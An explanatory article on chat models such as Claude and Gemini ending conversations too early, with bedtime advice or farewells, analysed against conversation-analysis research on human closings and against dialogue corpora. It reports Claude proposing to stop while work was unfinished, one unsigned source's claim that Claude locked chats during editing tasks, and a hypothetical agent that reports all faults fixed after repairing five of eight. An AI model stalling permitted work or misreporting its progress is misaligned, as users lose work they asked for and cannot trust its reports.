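# Why chat models move to end conversations, and what human closings explain

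## What does it look like when a chat model tries to end a conversation?

A chat model is a computer program that replies in writing to what a person types. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. People use chat models for quick questions, but also for programming, editing and other work that can go on for hours. A conversation normally lasts until the person stops typing.

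Sometimes a chat model writes as if the conversation were over while the person is still busy with it. It sums up the day's work, wishes the person good night or suggests carrying on tomorrow. One common explanation is that models imitate the human writing they learned from, in which people close conversations with words like these.

### Claude's bedtime messages

The best documented case is Claude, which became known in the spring of 2026 for telling users to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, a news report for Fortune, found hundreds of people describing this on Reddit, in posts going back months. Some users got a plain "get some rest", while others got more personal messages, often more than once. One user posted a reply from Claude that began "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight", so that user had evidently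 kept typing after the earlier ones.

The advice often came at an hour when it made no sense. "It often does it at like 8:30 in the morning," one Reddit user wrote, adding that Claude would then propose to pick things up again in the morning. A language model has no clock. Unless the software around it adds the time to the text it reads, it has only the conversation to go by, and a long debugging session looks much the same in the morning as at midnight. The real time of day is very unlikely to have prompted the advice in that case.

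PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traced the habit back to at least March 2026 and to models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7. In late May, a user who was programming late at night reported that Claude had tried to end the session, saying "your work will be better after some sleep". Glitchwire, an unsigned website and a weaker source, collected more complaints. A user of the social network Threads wrote in early April that the advice turned up in every chat sooner or later. Another was told "done enough for today" when just getting started. A user on X wrote on 11 May that this "was never a thing before 4.6". One developer had given Claude eight tasks, and at 4:15 in the afternoon, after finishing five of them, it wrote, "Should we call it a night and pick this up tomorrow?"

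Anthropic did not immediately answer Fortune's questions, but Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, replied on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and added, "We're aware of this and hoping to fix it in future models." The reply is evidence that the company accepted the behaviour was real and did not defend it as a feature. McAllister did not explain where the behaviour came from, and the reply does not show whether later models dropped it.

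Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these reports how common the behavior was. "Hundreds" is a count of complaints, and there is no figure for the conversations in which it didn't happen. Annoyed users are more likely to post than contented ones, and once a quirk is famous, more people notice and report it. PCWorld's writer used Claude and had never received the advice. The quoted snippets also leave out most of the conversation around them, so a reader cannot check whether the user had mentioned being tired earlier. Together, the posts and McAllister's reply establish that several Claude models did this to many people at times when it was unwelcome. They do not establish how often it happened or whether it became more common in the spring of 2026, though the remark about version 4.6 suggests that some users saw a change.

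### A player who leaves the game

Other models besides Claude also try to end conversations, and telling the user to sleep is only one way of doing it. In 2025 a developer posting as KichangKim asked on Google's developer forum, *Why does gemini-2.5-flash want to end the conversation quickly?* KichangKim's application uses language models to control virtual characters that talk to one another, present slide shows or play tabletop role-playing games. In KichangKim's example game, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the story as game master and also played one of the two adventurers, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the other.

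In a role-playing game, the adventurers found a suspicious treasure box and agreed to examine it. The game master announced that they had discovered a keyhole, and the GPT-4.1 player responded with pleasure. Then the Gemini player wrote, "Thank you for watching. See you later."

With GPT-4.1 in every role, the characters could play for more than half an hour, but KichangKim reported that games with Gemini never lasted more than five minutes. Telling the model not to finish the game until instructed had no effect. Another forum member suggested giving the model a positive aim instead of a prohibition and raising its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. KichangKim asked the model to keep the conversation going as long as possible, set the temperature to 2.0, and got "more stable and robust results". Because KichangKim made both changes together, it is unclear which one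 helped.

This is one developer's account of one application, and KichangKim had simplified the sample dialogue. It still adds two things to the Claude reports. The first is a rough comparison, in which the length of play was very different when the same application ran the same game with a different model. The second is the odd wording of the closing, "Thank you for watching." Nobody in the game was tired, it was not late, and an adventurer in front of a locked box has no audience to thank. People use that phrase to end videos and live streams, so the model seems to have put a closing from one kind of text into another, which suggests imitation.

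### What counts as a wrap-up move

A *wrap-up move* is a part of an assistant's reply that treats the conversation as ending when the user has not signalled an end. It may be a closing summary, good wishes, advice to get some rest or a proposal to continue another day. Answering a user's "good night" with "good night" is ordinary politeness, not a wrap-up move. "The user" means whoever the model is answering, so the definition also covers KichangKim's game, where the other parties were also models.

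The *wrap-up rate* is the share of assistant replies in a given kind of conversation that contain a wrap-up move. Anyone who reports this rate needs to specify the kind of conversation, because a figure for six-hour coding sessions can't be applied to homework questions. Neither Fortune nor PCWorld reported a rate.

Four other things involve something ending, and complaints about chat models often run them together with wrap-up moves.

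Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a reply is complete, the model produces a special end-of-turn token, which the user never sees. The software detects this token, stops generating text and waits for the next message. A one-word reply such as "Paris" ends with the same token as a long farewell, so the token is not evidence that the model has treated the conversation as over.

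When a model refuses a request, it does so because of the request's content. It may decline to forge a prescription, but offer to explain how prescriptions work and carry on talking. In the sleep reports, Claude proposed doing the work later, though it had no objection to the work itself.

Some Claude models also have a tool that locks a chat so the user can't send new messages in it. Anthropic reserves the tool for users who ask for it, or as a last resort when repeated attempts to redirect a conversation have failed. A wrap-up move leaves the chat open, so the user can ignore it and type the next question. The two may occur together. According to *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report*, an unsigned article that links to no user posts, Claude Opus 4.8 would write "let's just leave it there for today, we've done enough" during dull editing jobs and then trigger the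 tool. If that happened, the sentence was a wrap-up move and the lock was a separate act with far worse consequences for the user.

An agent stopping a task early is the hardest of the four to keep apart. An agent is a model that works through many steps, running programs and editing files, without waiting for a person between them. An agent that repairs five of eight faults and reports that everything is fixed has stopped early, but it has not treated the conversation as ending. The developer's afternoon with Claude combined the two, since three tasks were unfinished and Claude also proposed to call it a night. Other cases only resemble a wrap-up move. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a software developer described how Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for delegating office and programming work, kept acting as if there were time pressure after being told that there was no deadline. It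 was hurrying about a release but gave no sign that the conversation should close.

Applying the definition takes some judgement. The replies in this table are invented, to show where the difficulties lie.

| Situation | The model's reply | Wrap-up move? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is hunting a fault in a program and has just asked why a test fails. | Explains the failure, then adds: "Great progress tonight. Get some sleep and we'll fix the rest tomorrow." | Yes. The user asked a question and gave no sign of leaving. |
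| The user has asked for a soup recipe. | Gives the recipe, then adds: "Let me know if you need anything else." | No. The sentence sounds like a shop assistant near the end of a sale, but it invites another request. |
| The user mentions having been awake for thirty hours and asks for help with an essay. | Helps, then adds: "A nap might do more for this essay than another draft. Shall we look at the conclusion?" | No. This is advice about sleep, and the reply goes straight on with the work. |
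| The user is putting questions about a long contract, one clause at a time, with several clauses to go. | Answers, then adds: "To sum up what we covered today," followed by a list. | Yes, though a mild one. A summary alone would not count, but "today" treats the session as finished. |
| The user writes: "OK, that works, thanks." | "Glad it helped. Good luck with the presentation!" | Unclear. The thanks may be a goodbye or may only acknowledge the last answer. |

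The soup recipe matters for counting wrap-up moves because chat models offer further help so often that a researcher who included those offers would find wrap-up moves nearly everywhere, and would be measuring a habit of customer service. In the last row, the model's words are clear, but it is unclear whether the user's "OK, thanks" signals an end. That depends on how people use such words with one another.

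### How a chat model comes to write anything at all

Developers make a chat model in stages, and closings could enter at any of them.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, written *p*(next token | text so far), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After billions of adjustments, the model has learned a lot about which words tend to follow which situations. If people who write "that was the last bug, and it's past midnight" tend to say good night next, then "good night" becomes a likely continuation there, and a less likely one after "now for the second bug".

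The exact contents of the models' training data are mostly a trade secret. *System Card*, Willison's blog post about the safety document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, quotes the company's description of the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", together with non-public data. Willison called the description predictably vague. Those two models are older relatives of the ones in the sleep reports. Outsiders have no way to count how often someone says good night in such a mix.

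After pretraining, a model continues text of any kind and is not yet an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on example dialogues that show how an assistant should reply. Each dialogue has a last reply, and some of these may contain a farewell.

Then comes *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that judges rated better and less likely to give the kinds they rated worse. Anthropic describes using a process like this to prepare Claude for sensitive conversations. It rewards appropriate answers, and it decides what is appropriate using feedback from real people and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character. This stage can strengthen or weaken a habit, wherever the habit came from. For example, if judges tended to prefer replies that showed some concern for the user, the model would show concern more often,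 including where nobody wanted it.

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's first message. The *context window* is the most text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly 150,000 words. Some people suspect that models hurry to finish when they estimate that the window is nearly full, a behavior informally called *context anxiety*.

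Finally, a chat model writes only when the user has written. The software gives it the conversation so far, and the model produces a reply up to the end-of-turn token. It then doesn't run until another message arrives, so it spends no time waiting. Unless it has a tool like the one that locks a Claude chat, it cannot end the conversation. A person who says "I should let you go" usually gains something by it, if only the freedom to leave, but a model gains nothing of the kind from a wrap-up move. The model also cannot stay silent when there is nothing left to say, as a person can. Each message calls for a reply, and when the conversation reads as finished, a farewell may be the most likely text.

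### The imitation hypothesis

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, gave Fortune a version of the imitation idea. He suggested that Claude, having read "25,000 books" on the human need for sleep, may be repeating a phrase that its training data contained in similar situations. Nearly every phrase that a chat model writes has some precedent in human text, so the origin of the words "get some rest" is fairly easy to explain. As it stands, the idea doesn't explain why the words come when the user is in the middle of something.

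The hypothesis worth testing is therefore narrower. *A chat model writes wrap-up moves because it has learned from human text and example dialogues where closings tend to occur, and it produces one when the current conversation resembles those places, whether or not the user wants to stop.*

This hypothesis can be tested by comparing two conversations of equal length about the same program. In both, the user reports that the last fix worked. The user then mentions how long the session has been in the first conversation, and names the next fault to repair in the second. If the model is imitating human closings, the wrap-up rate should be clearly higher in the first. If the rate is the same in both and rises only as the context window fills up, that would count against imitation but not refute it, since a model could also have learned that conversations rarely run so long. A more direct test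 would train two copies of one model on the same dialogues, with the closings removed from one set. The copy that never saw the closings should produce fewer wrap-up moves.

The cases already described also weaken the imitation hypothesis somewhat. GPT-4.1 learned from human text too, yet it stayed in KichangKim's game. Claude models before version 4.6 were trained on text with plenty of good nights, but at least one user remembered no bedtime advice from them. Imitation may explain the words models use to close a conversation, and even when they use them, but it still leaves open what differs between a model that closes too early and one that doesn't.

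## How do people bring a conversation to a close?

If chat models imitate how people close conversations, their closings should appear at the same kinds of points in a conversation. Sociologists know a good deal about those points because for more than fifty years they have studied recordings of people saying goodbye.

Most later researchers start from the account in *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973). Schegloff and Sacks were founders of conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that uses recordings to study how ordinary talk is organised. Sacks distrusted invented examples because close observation turns up things that nobody would think to make up (Heritage, *Conversation Analysis*), so the two worked from tapes and transcripts, many of them of telephone calls. Telephone calls are a better guide to typed chat than face-to-face conversations are, because callers cannot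 see each other and have to close with words alone.

### Why people cannot just stop talking

Schegloff and Sacks begin with turn-taking. In a conversation, one person speaks at a time and the speakers keep changing. Whenever someone reaches a point where an utterance could be complete, it becomes another person's turn. The same rule applies to every utterance that follows, so nothing in turn-taking itself brings the conversation to an end.

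People can't end a conversation just by falling silent, because a listener attributes the silence to a particular person and looks for a meaning in it. In one of the recordings, a speaker tells of a man who telephoned his hosts and asked them to reserve a room for his parents. "A deep silence" followed at the other end. The man took it as an unhappy response and added that his parents would pay for themselves. If someone went quiet to end a conversation, the other person would likewise hear annoyance or bad manners, and the conversation would still be going on.

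To end a conversation, both people have to reach a point together where one finishes, the other does not begin, and neither takes the silence for someone's failure to speak. Schegloff and Sacks call this the closing problem, though people usually solve it without noticing.

The familiar way to close a conversation is for both people to say goodbye. "Bye" answered by "bye" is a *terminal exchange*, which is a kind of *adjacency pair*. An adjacency pair is two utterances by different speakers, one right after the other, in which the first makes the second expected. A question and its answer form an adjacency pair, and so do two greetings. The terminal exchange solves the closing problem by marking the exact point, after the second "bye", at which nobody has to speak next.

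A single "bye" is not enough, because its speaker needs the second "bye" to tell whether the other person has understood and agreed. If someone says "goodbye" and hangs up before the other person can answer, the other person will probably take it as anger. Heritage observes that, in general, people notice when the second half of an adjacency pair doesn't come. They may repeat the first half, complain, or conclude that the other person is rude or not listening.

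### The offer to close

Even so, a speaker cannot say "bye" at just any moment. People often hold back something they want to say until the conversation happens to lead up to it, and sometimes it never does. Schegloff and Sacks cite a meeting at Columbia University's engineering school, arranged so that students could complain to the dean. Nobody complained, and one student explained afterwards, "The conversation never got around to that." A sudden "bye" calls for an immediate "bye" in reply, which leaves the other person no chance to say what they were holding back. Some of it can't wait for a later conversation, because news goes out of date.

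For this reason people usually give notice, and one way to do so is a *pre-closing*. Typical ones are "We-ell", "O.K." and "So-oo", spoken with a falling tone and with nothing else in the turn. The speaker passes, which shows that they have nothing to add for now and gives the other person a free turn, in which a new subject will not sound abrupt. That subject may lead to others. In one conversation with an eighty-five-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page twenty. Schegloff and Sacks do not regard a pre-closing that leads to more talk as a failure, since half its purpose is to let people bring up what they have not yet mentioned.

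The first "O.K." is only a possible pre-closing, because the other person's response determines whether it becomes one. If they have nothing to raise either, they answer with another "O.K.", and the *closing section* has begun. This section runs from the accepted pre-closing to the terminal exchange.

The timing of a phrase matters as much as its wording. "O.K." in the middle of an explanation just shows that someone is listening, but it can serve as an offer to close the conversation once a topic has recognisably ended. Many topics never end this way, since talk tends to drift from one subject into a related one. Speakers who want to end a topic clearly can do so together, with "Okay?" and "Alright", or one of them can sum it up in a proverb. Proverbs are easy to agree with, and once the other person has agreed, there is little left to say on the topic.

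A telephone call between Dorrinne and Theresa shows how two people can both recognize that a conversation is ending without either saying so. Dorrinne describes something as "just like bringin the blood up". Theresa answers with conventional wisdom, "things uh always work out for the best", and Dorrinne agrees before Theresa has finished the last word, saying "Oh certainly." That finishes the topic. Dorrinne then says "Alright Tess", which raises no subject and asks for nothing. Theresa could now bring up something new, but she accepts the move to close by saying "Uh huh" and "Okay". Dorrinne says "G'bye" and Theresa says "Goodnight".

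The same analysis applies when a user tells an assistant "OK, that works, thanks". The user says this after a problem is solved, where a pre-closing would go, but may only be acknowledging the solution. The thanks make it slightly more likely that the user is leaving, because people also use "thank you" in terminal exchanges. Hansen has studied how they use it in the closing section of British service calls. Still, the user has only passed the turn. An assistant that writes "Glad it helped" passes it back and leaves the choice open. If it adds "Good luck with the presentation!", it has started the closing section without waiting to see whether the user wanted to close.

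### Reasons for ending now

When one speaker says "O.K." and the other answers "O.K.", they have also established a legitimate reason to stop, which is that neither has anything more to say. Schegloff and Sacks call such a reason a *warrant*. Here nobody states the warrant, but in other pre-closings a speaker does. The most familiar of these is "I gotta go", which can interrupt an unfinished topic and does not invite the other person to bring up anything else.

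Many spoken warrants refer to the other person's interests. On the telephone, the choice depends on who made the call. A caller can say, "I'll letchu go. I don't wanna tie up your phone," while the person who picked up can say, "This is costing you a lot of money." Some warrants refer to something from earlier in the conversation. In one call, the person who answered mentioned watching a television programme, and several minutes later the caller closed with "Okay, I letcha go back tuh watch yer Daktari." Routine questions at the start of a call can also provide a warrant. Someone who has asked "how are you feeling?" and heard a weary answer can end with "why don't you lie down and take a nap?"

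A closing section may contain only two goodbyes, but people often add more. They arrange to meet, repeat an earlier arrangement ("See you Wednesday"), or go back to the reason for the call. The extra talk gives them time to get ready for what follows, such as hanging up or, on a visit, collecting their things.

Either person can reopen the conversation at any point in the closing section, though they usually mark new material as out of place. A caller to a broadcaster named Crandall had already said "Okay, thank you" before adding, "Oh by the way," and praising the new programmes. Another speaker spent a long time arranging a visit, down to the cup of coffee, before saying "I did wanna tell you" and reporting that someone they both knew had died. In a third call, one speaker had already said "bye bye". After a pause, the other said "Hello?" instead of returning the goodbye, and admitted to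 having nothing particular to say, only "didn't feel like hanging up". After an interruption like these, the speakers have to start a new closing section, because a "bye" on its own is not enough to end the conversation.

*Moving out of closings* (Button, 1987) examines how people turn down an offered closing. *Closing Up Closings* (LeBaron and Jones, 2002) gives an example of one technique from that work, asking for a topic without supplying one: "Is there anything else of interest that happened to you today?" The speaker shows a willingness to go on just when the conversation seemed about to end. An assistant's stock phrase "Let me know if you need anything else" has a similar effect, although it does not require an answer. That effect is another reason not to count the phrase as a wrap-up move.

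### "Get some rest" as a human closing

The message Claude users complained about was roughly "get some rest and we'll pick back up in the morning". People close conversations with similar words. Schegloff and Sacks give "why don't you lie down and take a nap?" as an example of an utterance whose grammar is misleading. In the right place, they say, the hearer takes it as the start of a closing, not as a question to be answered with "Because".

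One of their recorded calls is even closer to the sleep message. A man named Jack had phoned Judy with an invitation and learned that Judy was going out to dinner. Jack told Judy to "get on your clothes" and "collect some of that free food", adding that "we'll make it some other time". Judy said, "Okay then Jack," and they exchanged goodbyes. As in the sleep message, Jack told the other person to do something pleasant or sensible and then promised to resume later. By saying "Okay", Judy accepted the proposal to end the call but did not commit to getting dressed.

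In Mandarin, caring advice is a regular way to begin closing a conversation. Dong and Wu analysed 200 everyday telephone calls for *Generic solicitude in sequence-initial position as a practice for pre-closing proposals* (2020) and found that speakers often start the closing with a short imperative made of an adjective, the word *dianr* ("a bit") and a verb. The everyday sentence *zao dianr xiuxi*, "get to bed a bit earlier", has this form. The other person frequently gives a minimal reply, and the goodbyes follow. A model that has read text in many languages could have learned from more than one of them that telling people to rest is a way of saying goodbye, though the English-language complaints about Claude give no reason to think that the habit came from Chinese text. The model may also have learned routines that work less well in other cultures. *How to close a telephone call in Chinese*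 (Shi, Kádár and colleagues, 2024) set out to explain why the end of a Chinese call can irritate foreigners.

The table sets the sleep message beside the parts of a human closing.

| Part of a closing | A human example | In the sleep message |
|---|---|---|
| End of a topic | "Things always work out for the best," and the other person agrees. | Sometimes praise or a summary of the work. In the reported cases the work was often unfinished. |
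| Pre-closing that passes the turn | "O.K.", and then a wait | Missing |
| Acceptance | A second "O.K." | Missing. The reply continues as if the user had given it. |
| Spoken warrant | "I letcha go back tuh watch yer Daktari." | "Get some rest" |
| Arrangement | "We'll make it some other time." | "We'll pick back up in the morning" |
| Terminal exchange | "Bye bye," twice | At most the first half, such as "good night" |

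The message has the parts of a closing that are recognisable phrases, but lacks the two parts that depend on the other person. In Dorrinne and Theresa's call, Theresa had a turn in which she could have said "Wait, there's something else", and she chose not to. A chat model's user gets the warrant and the arrangement in a single block of text, attached to the answer to a question.

Jack packed as much into one turn, so the number of parts in a message cannot be the whole problem. His sentence was acceptable because of what came before it. The purpose of the call was to invite Judy, but she could not accept and had a dinner to get to, so she had supplied the warrant for ending it. Likewise, the nap sentence suits someone who has mentioned being tired. When Claude told a user to rest at half past eight in the morning, the user had probably not mentioned anything like that.

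After an "O.K.", a new topic is one of the two replies that the speaker has made room for. A user told to "get some rest" can still type the next question, as many did, but has to disregard advice to do so and may get it again, as at least one Claude user did. Judy would not have expected Jack to call back and ask why she was not dressed yet, but a repeated instruction to sleep reads as a real instruction. Heritage notes that speakers differ in their rights to issue directives to one another, and few users would grant an assistant a parent's right to send a child to bed.

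Schegloff and Sacks also describe a kind of offer that would be much easier to turn down. Before starting on a topic, a speaker may ask "Are you busy?" or "Am I taking you away from yer dinner?" These questions give the other person a chance to end the conversation, but the expected outcome is that it continues. An assistant that had reason to think a user was tired could write, "Do you want to start on the next fault now, or leave it for today?", and a user who wanted to continue would only have to say so.

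Chat models may bring up sleep because they have fewer warrants for closing a conversation than people do. A person can leave because the baby is crying or the dinner is burning. A chat model has no such demands on it, so unless it makes one up, it has to point to the finished work or to the user's interests, and every user has an interest in sleep. This is a guess from the structure of closings, and nobody has tested it.

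### When one party is a professional

Either person may start the closing when friends talk, but in a consultation the professional commonly does. In *Advance care planning with older Norwegian adults in their homes*, the physician began the final part of every conversation, and the farewell was typically something like "see you next week". LeBaron and Jones describe Heath's films of British doctors, who would hand over a prescription and say, "You can take it down to the reception." Most patients then turned their bodies as if to leave, but others used posture to keep the consultation going.

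The difficulty is easier to see in psychotherapy, where time may run out while the patient is still in the middle of something. Dittmann (2016), in *Moving closer*, analysed the ends of all 28 sessions in one short course of therapy from the 1980s. The therapist opened the closing and the patient usually held back any unfinished topics, but the therapist still needed the patient's cooperation. At the end of the twelfth session, the patient started talking about a loss of self-esteem after the therapist had begun to close. The therapist let the patient speak, called it something they could examine, and went on closing. In six sessions, the two kept talking after saying goodbye. This happened mostly in the first third of the therapy and hardly at all towards the end, as if the pair had learned how to finish. The study covers only one patient and one therapist, so we can't tell whether other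 pairs do the same.

A chat assistant is more like the doctor or the therapist than like Jack, because the user brings a problem and the assistant helps. If a model has learned from written consultations that the helper ends the conversation, it may do the same. But the professional has other patients waiting and a next appointment scheduled. When Dittmann's therapist ended a session by mentioning "next Monday", this referred to a real session. An assistant that says "We'll pick back up in the morning" has no appointment scheduled and is available at any hour.

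In *Closing matters*, Raymond and Zimmerman (2016) used recordings of calls to American emergency services to distinguish completing the business of a call from ending the call itself. People coordinate the two, and the coordination can go wrong. A chat assistant can also complete a piece of business without ending the conversation. It can say "All the tests pass now", which a user will usually be glad to know, without adding "Let's call it a night".

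Schegloff and Sacks also note that when both sides expect a conversation to be about one thing, the end of that topic is the natural place to close. If the person who was called tries to close there and the caller does not go along, the caller may be unsatisfied with how the matter was settled. In a chat, the user is always the caller. The model's wrap-up comes in the same message as its answer, before the user has had a chance to find out whether the answer works and judge whether the business is finished.

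### Typing, and a medium without a closing problem

Typed conversations can have closings too. In *Two Patterns for Conversational Closings in Instant Message Discourse*, Raclaw (2008) collected logs from 17 students at the University of Colorado who used AOL Instant Messenger, a chat program popular at the time. The logs included 58 conversations with a closing. In the more common pattern, the students followed the order used on the telephone, which Button had named the archetype closing. They used one pair of utterances to offer and accept the end and a second pair to say goodbye, and added material suited to instant messaging. In the other pattern, an automatic notice took the place of a turn. The software displayed a line such as "is away" or "has signed off" when a user set an away message or logged out.

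The students could have stopped typing at any time, but they mostly said goodbye, probably partly because someone at another keyboard would have been left waiting. The closing problem disappears with a chat model, which does not run between messages, because no one is left waiting when the user stops writing. The model does not need permission to stop either, because every reply hands the turn back to the user. If the user later remembers another question, they can usually ask it in the same thread.

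Human closings solve a turn-taking problem that the chat interface has removed. This gives the imitation hypothesis some support, because a habit that has no use where it appears may well have come from somewhere else. The support is weak because preference training could produce the same good wishes, and a reminder to sleep could help a tired user whether or not it solved a turn-taking problem.

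Schegloff and Sacks end their paper with people who don't need closings, such as members of a household in their living room, colleagues who share an office and passengers in a car. They describe these people as being in "a continuing state of incipient talk". People in this state can speak, fall silent for twenty minutes and speak again without saying hello or goodbye. No one in particular is held responsible for the silence. Schegloff and Sacks call it an adjournment, and think that people manage it differently from a closing.

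There is a good case for treating a chat thread the same way. Users leave mid-task and return after lunch with "now the second function", without a greeting, and this causes no problem. On this view, an assistant that says good night after every stretch of work is like a colleague at the next desk who says goodbye whenever the talk dies down.

The comparison has weaknesses. Office colleagues can see whether the other is still there, but a model receives no sign of the user between messages, not even the notice that told Raclaw's students a friend was away. In many chats, someone opens a new thread, asks how long to boil an egg and never comes back, which looks more like a call to an information line than an afternoon in a shared office. And even people in continuing contact say goodbye when they go home. Schegloff and Sacks mention telephone calls in which one caller speaks to several members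 of a family in turn. The last conversation may be the only one to get a full closing, because it is the one that ends the call.

A user who works with an assistant all evening may reach a real end and want to mark it, but only the user knows when that is. The thread may be like a shared office, where a pause needs no closing, or like a service call, where the caller should be satisfied before the call ends. Neither comparison gives the assistant a reason to announce the end while the user is still asking questions.

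A chat model has to judge from text alone, and being unable to see the other person is a larger handicap than it may seem. LeBaron and Jones criticised the telephone studies for leaving out bodies and surroundings. They analysed a video from a beauty salon in which a customer recognised a former schoolteacher. The teacher moved to end the reunion before the former pupil seemed ready, by turning towards the hairdressers and the hairdressing. Goodwin's *Unilateral Departure* (1987) uses a video of a picnic in a back garden to examine a departure that looked like one person's decision but, on close inspection, showed "quite careful attention to others".

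### How well people time their endings

So far this has been about how people end conversations, and it would be easy to suppose that the method gets them out at the right moment. Adam Mastroianni, then a doctoral student in psychology at Harvard, and colleagues tested that in 2021. Mastroianni retells the work in *Do conversations end when people want them to?*

They first asked 806 people online how long their most recent in-person conversation had lasted, and whether and when they had felt ready for it to end. Most had been talking to someone close to them. According to Loughborough University's summary of a commentary on the study, 88% of the conversations were between people who had known each other for at least a year. Only 17% of respondents said the conversation had ended when they first felt ready. For 48% it had gone on too long, and 34% had never felt ready to stop. On average,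 the conversations were seven minutes longer or shorter than respondents wanted.

A survey collects only one person's account of a conversation, and outside events end many conversations. The researchers therefore brought 366 people into a laboratory in pairs and told them to talk for as long as they liked, from one to 45 minutes. Everyone had to stay for the full hour, so finishing early did not let them leave sooner. Of the 183 pairs, 57 were still talking when the time ran out. The main analysis excluded these pairs because they had not chosen when to stop, but including them did not change the results.

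Among the 126 pairs that remained, 16% of participants said the conversation had ended when they wanted, 52% would have liked it to end sooner and 31% would have liked it to continue. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports that about 2% of the conversations ended when both people wanted. Only 30% ended when at least one of them wanted. Partners' preferred end times differed by ten minutes on average, and people who guessed when their partner had wanted to stop were off by nine minutes.

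These numbers come from people's memories of what they wanted. The researchers considered giving participants a hidden pedal to press when they felt ready to leave, but dropped the idea, partly because the pedal clicked. In a further study that checked whether the wish to leave passes, 91% of those who had felt ready to leave said the feeling lasted until the end. Schroeder, in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, still asks what it means to want a conversation to end.

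Conversation analysts Fasulo and Nomikou, writing for The Conversation (2021), drew a different lesson. They called the 2% figure "a cause for celebration", since it meant that in the other 98% people were adjusting to each other and leaving without hurting anyone. The two readings are compatible. A closing section exists to let two people part on good terms, and it does that well, but it isn't meant to reveal when each of them would prefer to leave. The laboratory pairs did not learn this about each other, and most of them still enjoyed their conversations.

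Mastroianni compares a conversation to a motorway, where a driver who wants to leave has to wait for an exit or take one too soon. The exits correspond closely to the topic ends that Schegloff and Sacks described. A transcript shows where topics end, but not how much earlier or later the speakers wanted to leave. A model trained on such text could learn to recognise topic ends very well and still learn little about when people want to stop talking. In a long programming session, each repaired fault ends a topic, often with an "OK" or a "great, thanks" from the user, but a user with eight faults to fix intends to continue after each of the first seven.

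## How often do closings occur in the dialogues models learn from?

A model can only imitate closings that its training text contains, and it can only learn to expect them where they occur in that text. Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind Claude or Gemini, but researchers have published large collections of dialogue, called corpora, and trained smaller models on some of them. These corpora contain recorded human talk, dialogue that people were asked to write, logs of people using chatbots, or dialogue that models wrote. They differ greatly in how long the conversations run and how they end.

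The definition of a turn also differs. Researchers usually count each person's contribution to a human dialogue as one turn, while chatbot logs normally count a user's message and the reply together as one. Eight speaker turns of human talk therefore correspond to four chatbot turns.

### Telephone calls between strangers

Switchboard is a corpus of telephone calls in which two strangers, paired at random, chatted about a topic of general interest. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Stolcke, Ries and colleagues used 1,155 of these calls, containing about 205,000 utterances, or 177 per call. Eight graduate students in linguistics gave each utterance one of 42 labels for its function in the conversation. They labeled 1% of utterances "conventional-closing", the label for utterances such as "Well, it's been nice talking to you".

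Closings are a small share of utterances because a call needs only a couple of them. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* reports 2,486 conventional closings in 197,000 utterances. That is slightly more than two per call, about what one would expect if each speaker contributed one. Conventional openings are much rarer, at 220 in the table in *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions defined by the ISO 24617-2* (2020). Thanks make up less than 0.1% of utterances, perhaps because neither stranger has done the other a favour.

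These are counts of utterances, so they do not give the share of calls that ended with a farewell, since a long goodbye could contain five closings and an abrupt call none. Still, if a model learned from such transcripts, about one in eighty utterances in its training data would be a closing.

### Dialogue that people wrote to order

Someone who writes a dialogue has to end it. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) collected 13,118 written dialogues from websites for people learning English. They average 7.9 speaker turns, compared with more than 150 in Switchboard, and the paper lists as an advantage that they "usually end after reasonable speaker turns". Three experts labelled every utterance as informing, questioning, directing or committing, but they had no label for closings, so the corpus has no count of them. The nearest figure is that 28% of the dialogues end on a happy note,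 which may or may not come from a farewell.

Other written dialogues simulate a person using a service. In *MultiWOZ* (2018), one person played the user and another played the computer system. Its 10,438 dialogues average 8.93 speaker turns when they cover one subject area and 15.39 when they cover several.

*End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2021) describes a corpus of customer support dialogues in which people paid online wrote the last exchange. Their instructions included "Make sure the agent's response ends the conversation," a request for a warm note, and a warning that work that ignored the rules would be rejected. If the writers followed these instructions, nearly every dialogue ends with a closing from the agent.

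Human helpers also work towards a close without being told to. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat service in which crowd workers, people doing small paid tasks online, jointly acted as the assistant. They often could not tell whether a user had finished, so they repeatedly asked, "Anything else?" One user, who had asked what to eat after dental surgery, replied, "Maybe not now.. Why keep asking?" "Anything else?" is a helper's question that belongs to the end of a service conversation, although it is not itself a wrap-up move.

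### Logs of people using chatbots

People mostly have short conversations with chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. The conversations averaged 2.54 turns. About 59% consisted of one message and one reply, and 3.7% went beyond ten turns. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million conversations from a website where visitors compare models, with an average of two turns. ShareGPT, a collection of 94,145 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, averages 3.51 turns.

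Newer studies report similar results. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that people had made public on five services. The mean length is 4.62 turns but the median is two, because a minority of very long chats raises the mean. People may also be more likely to share a long chat than a quick question. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students, which contain 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats, or about three turns per chat.

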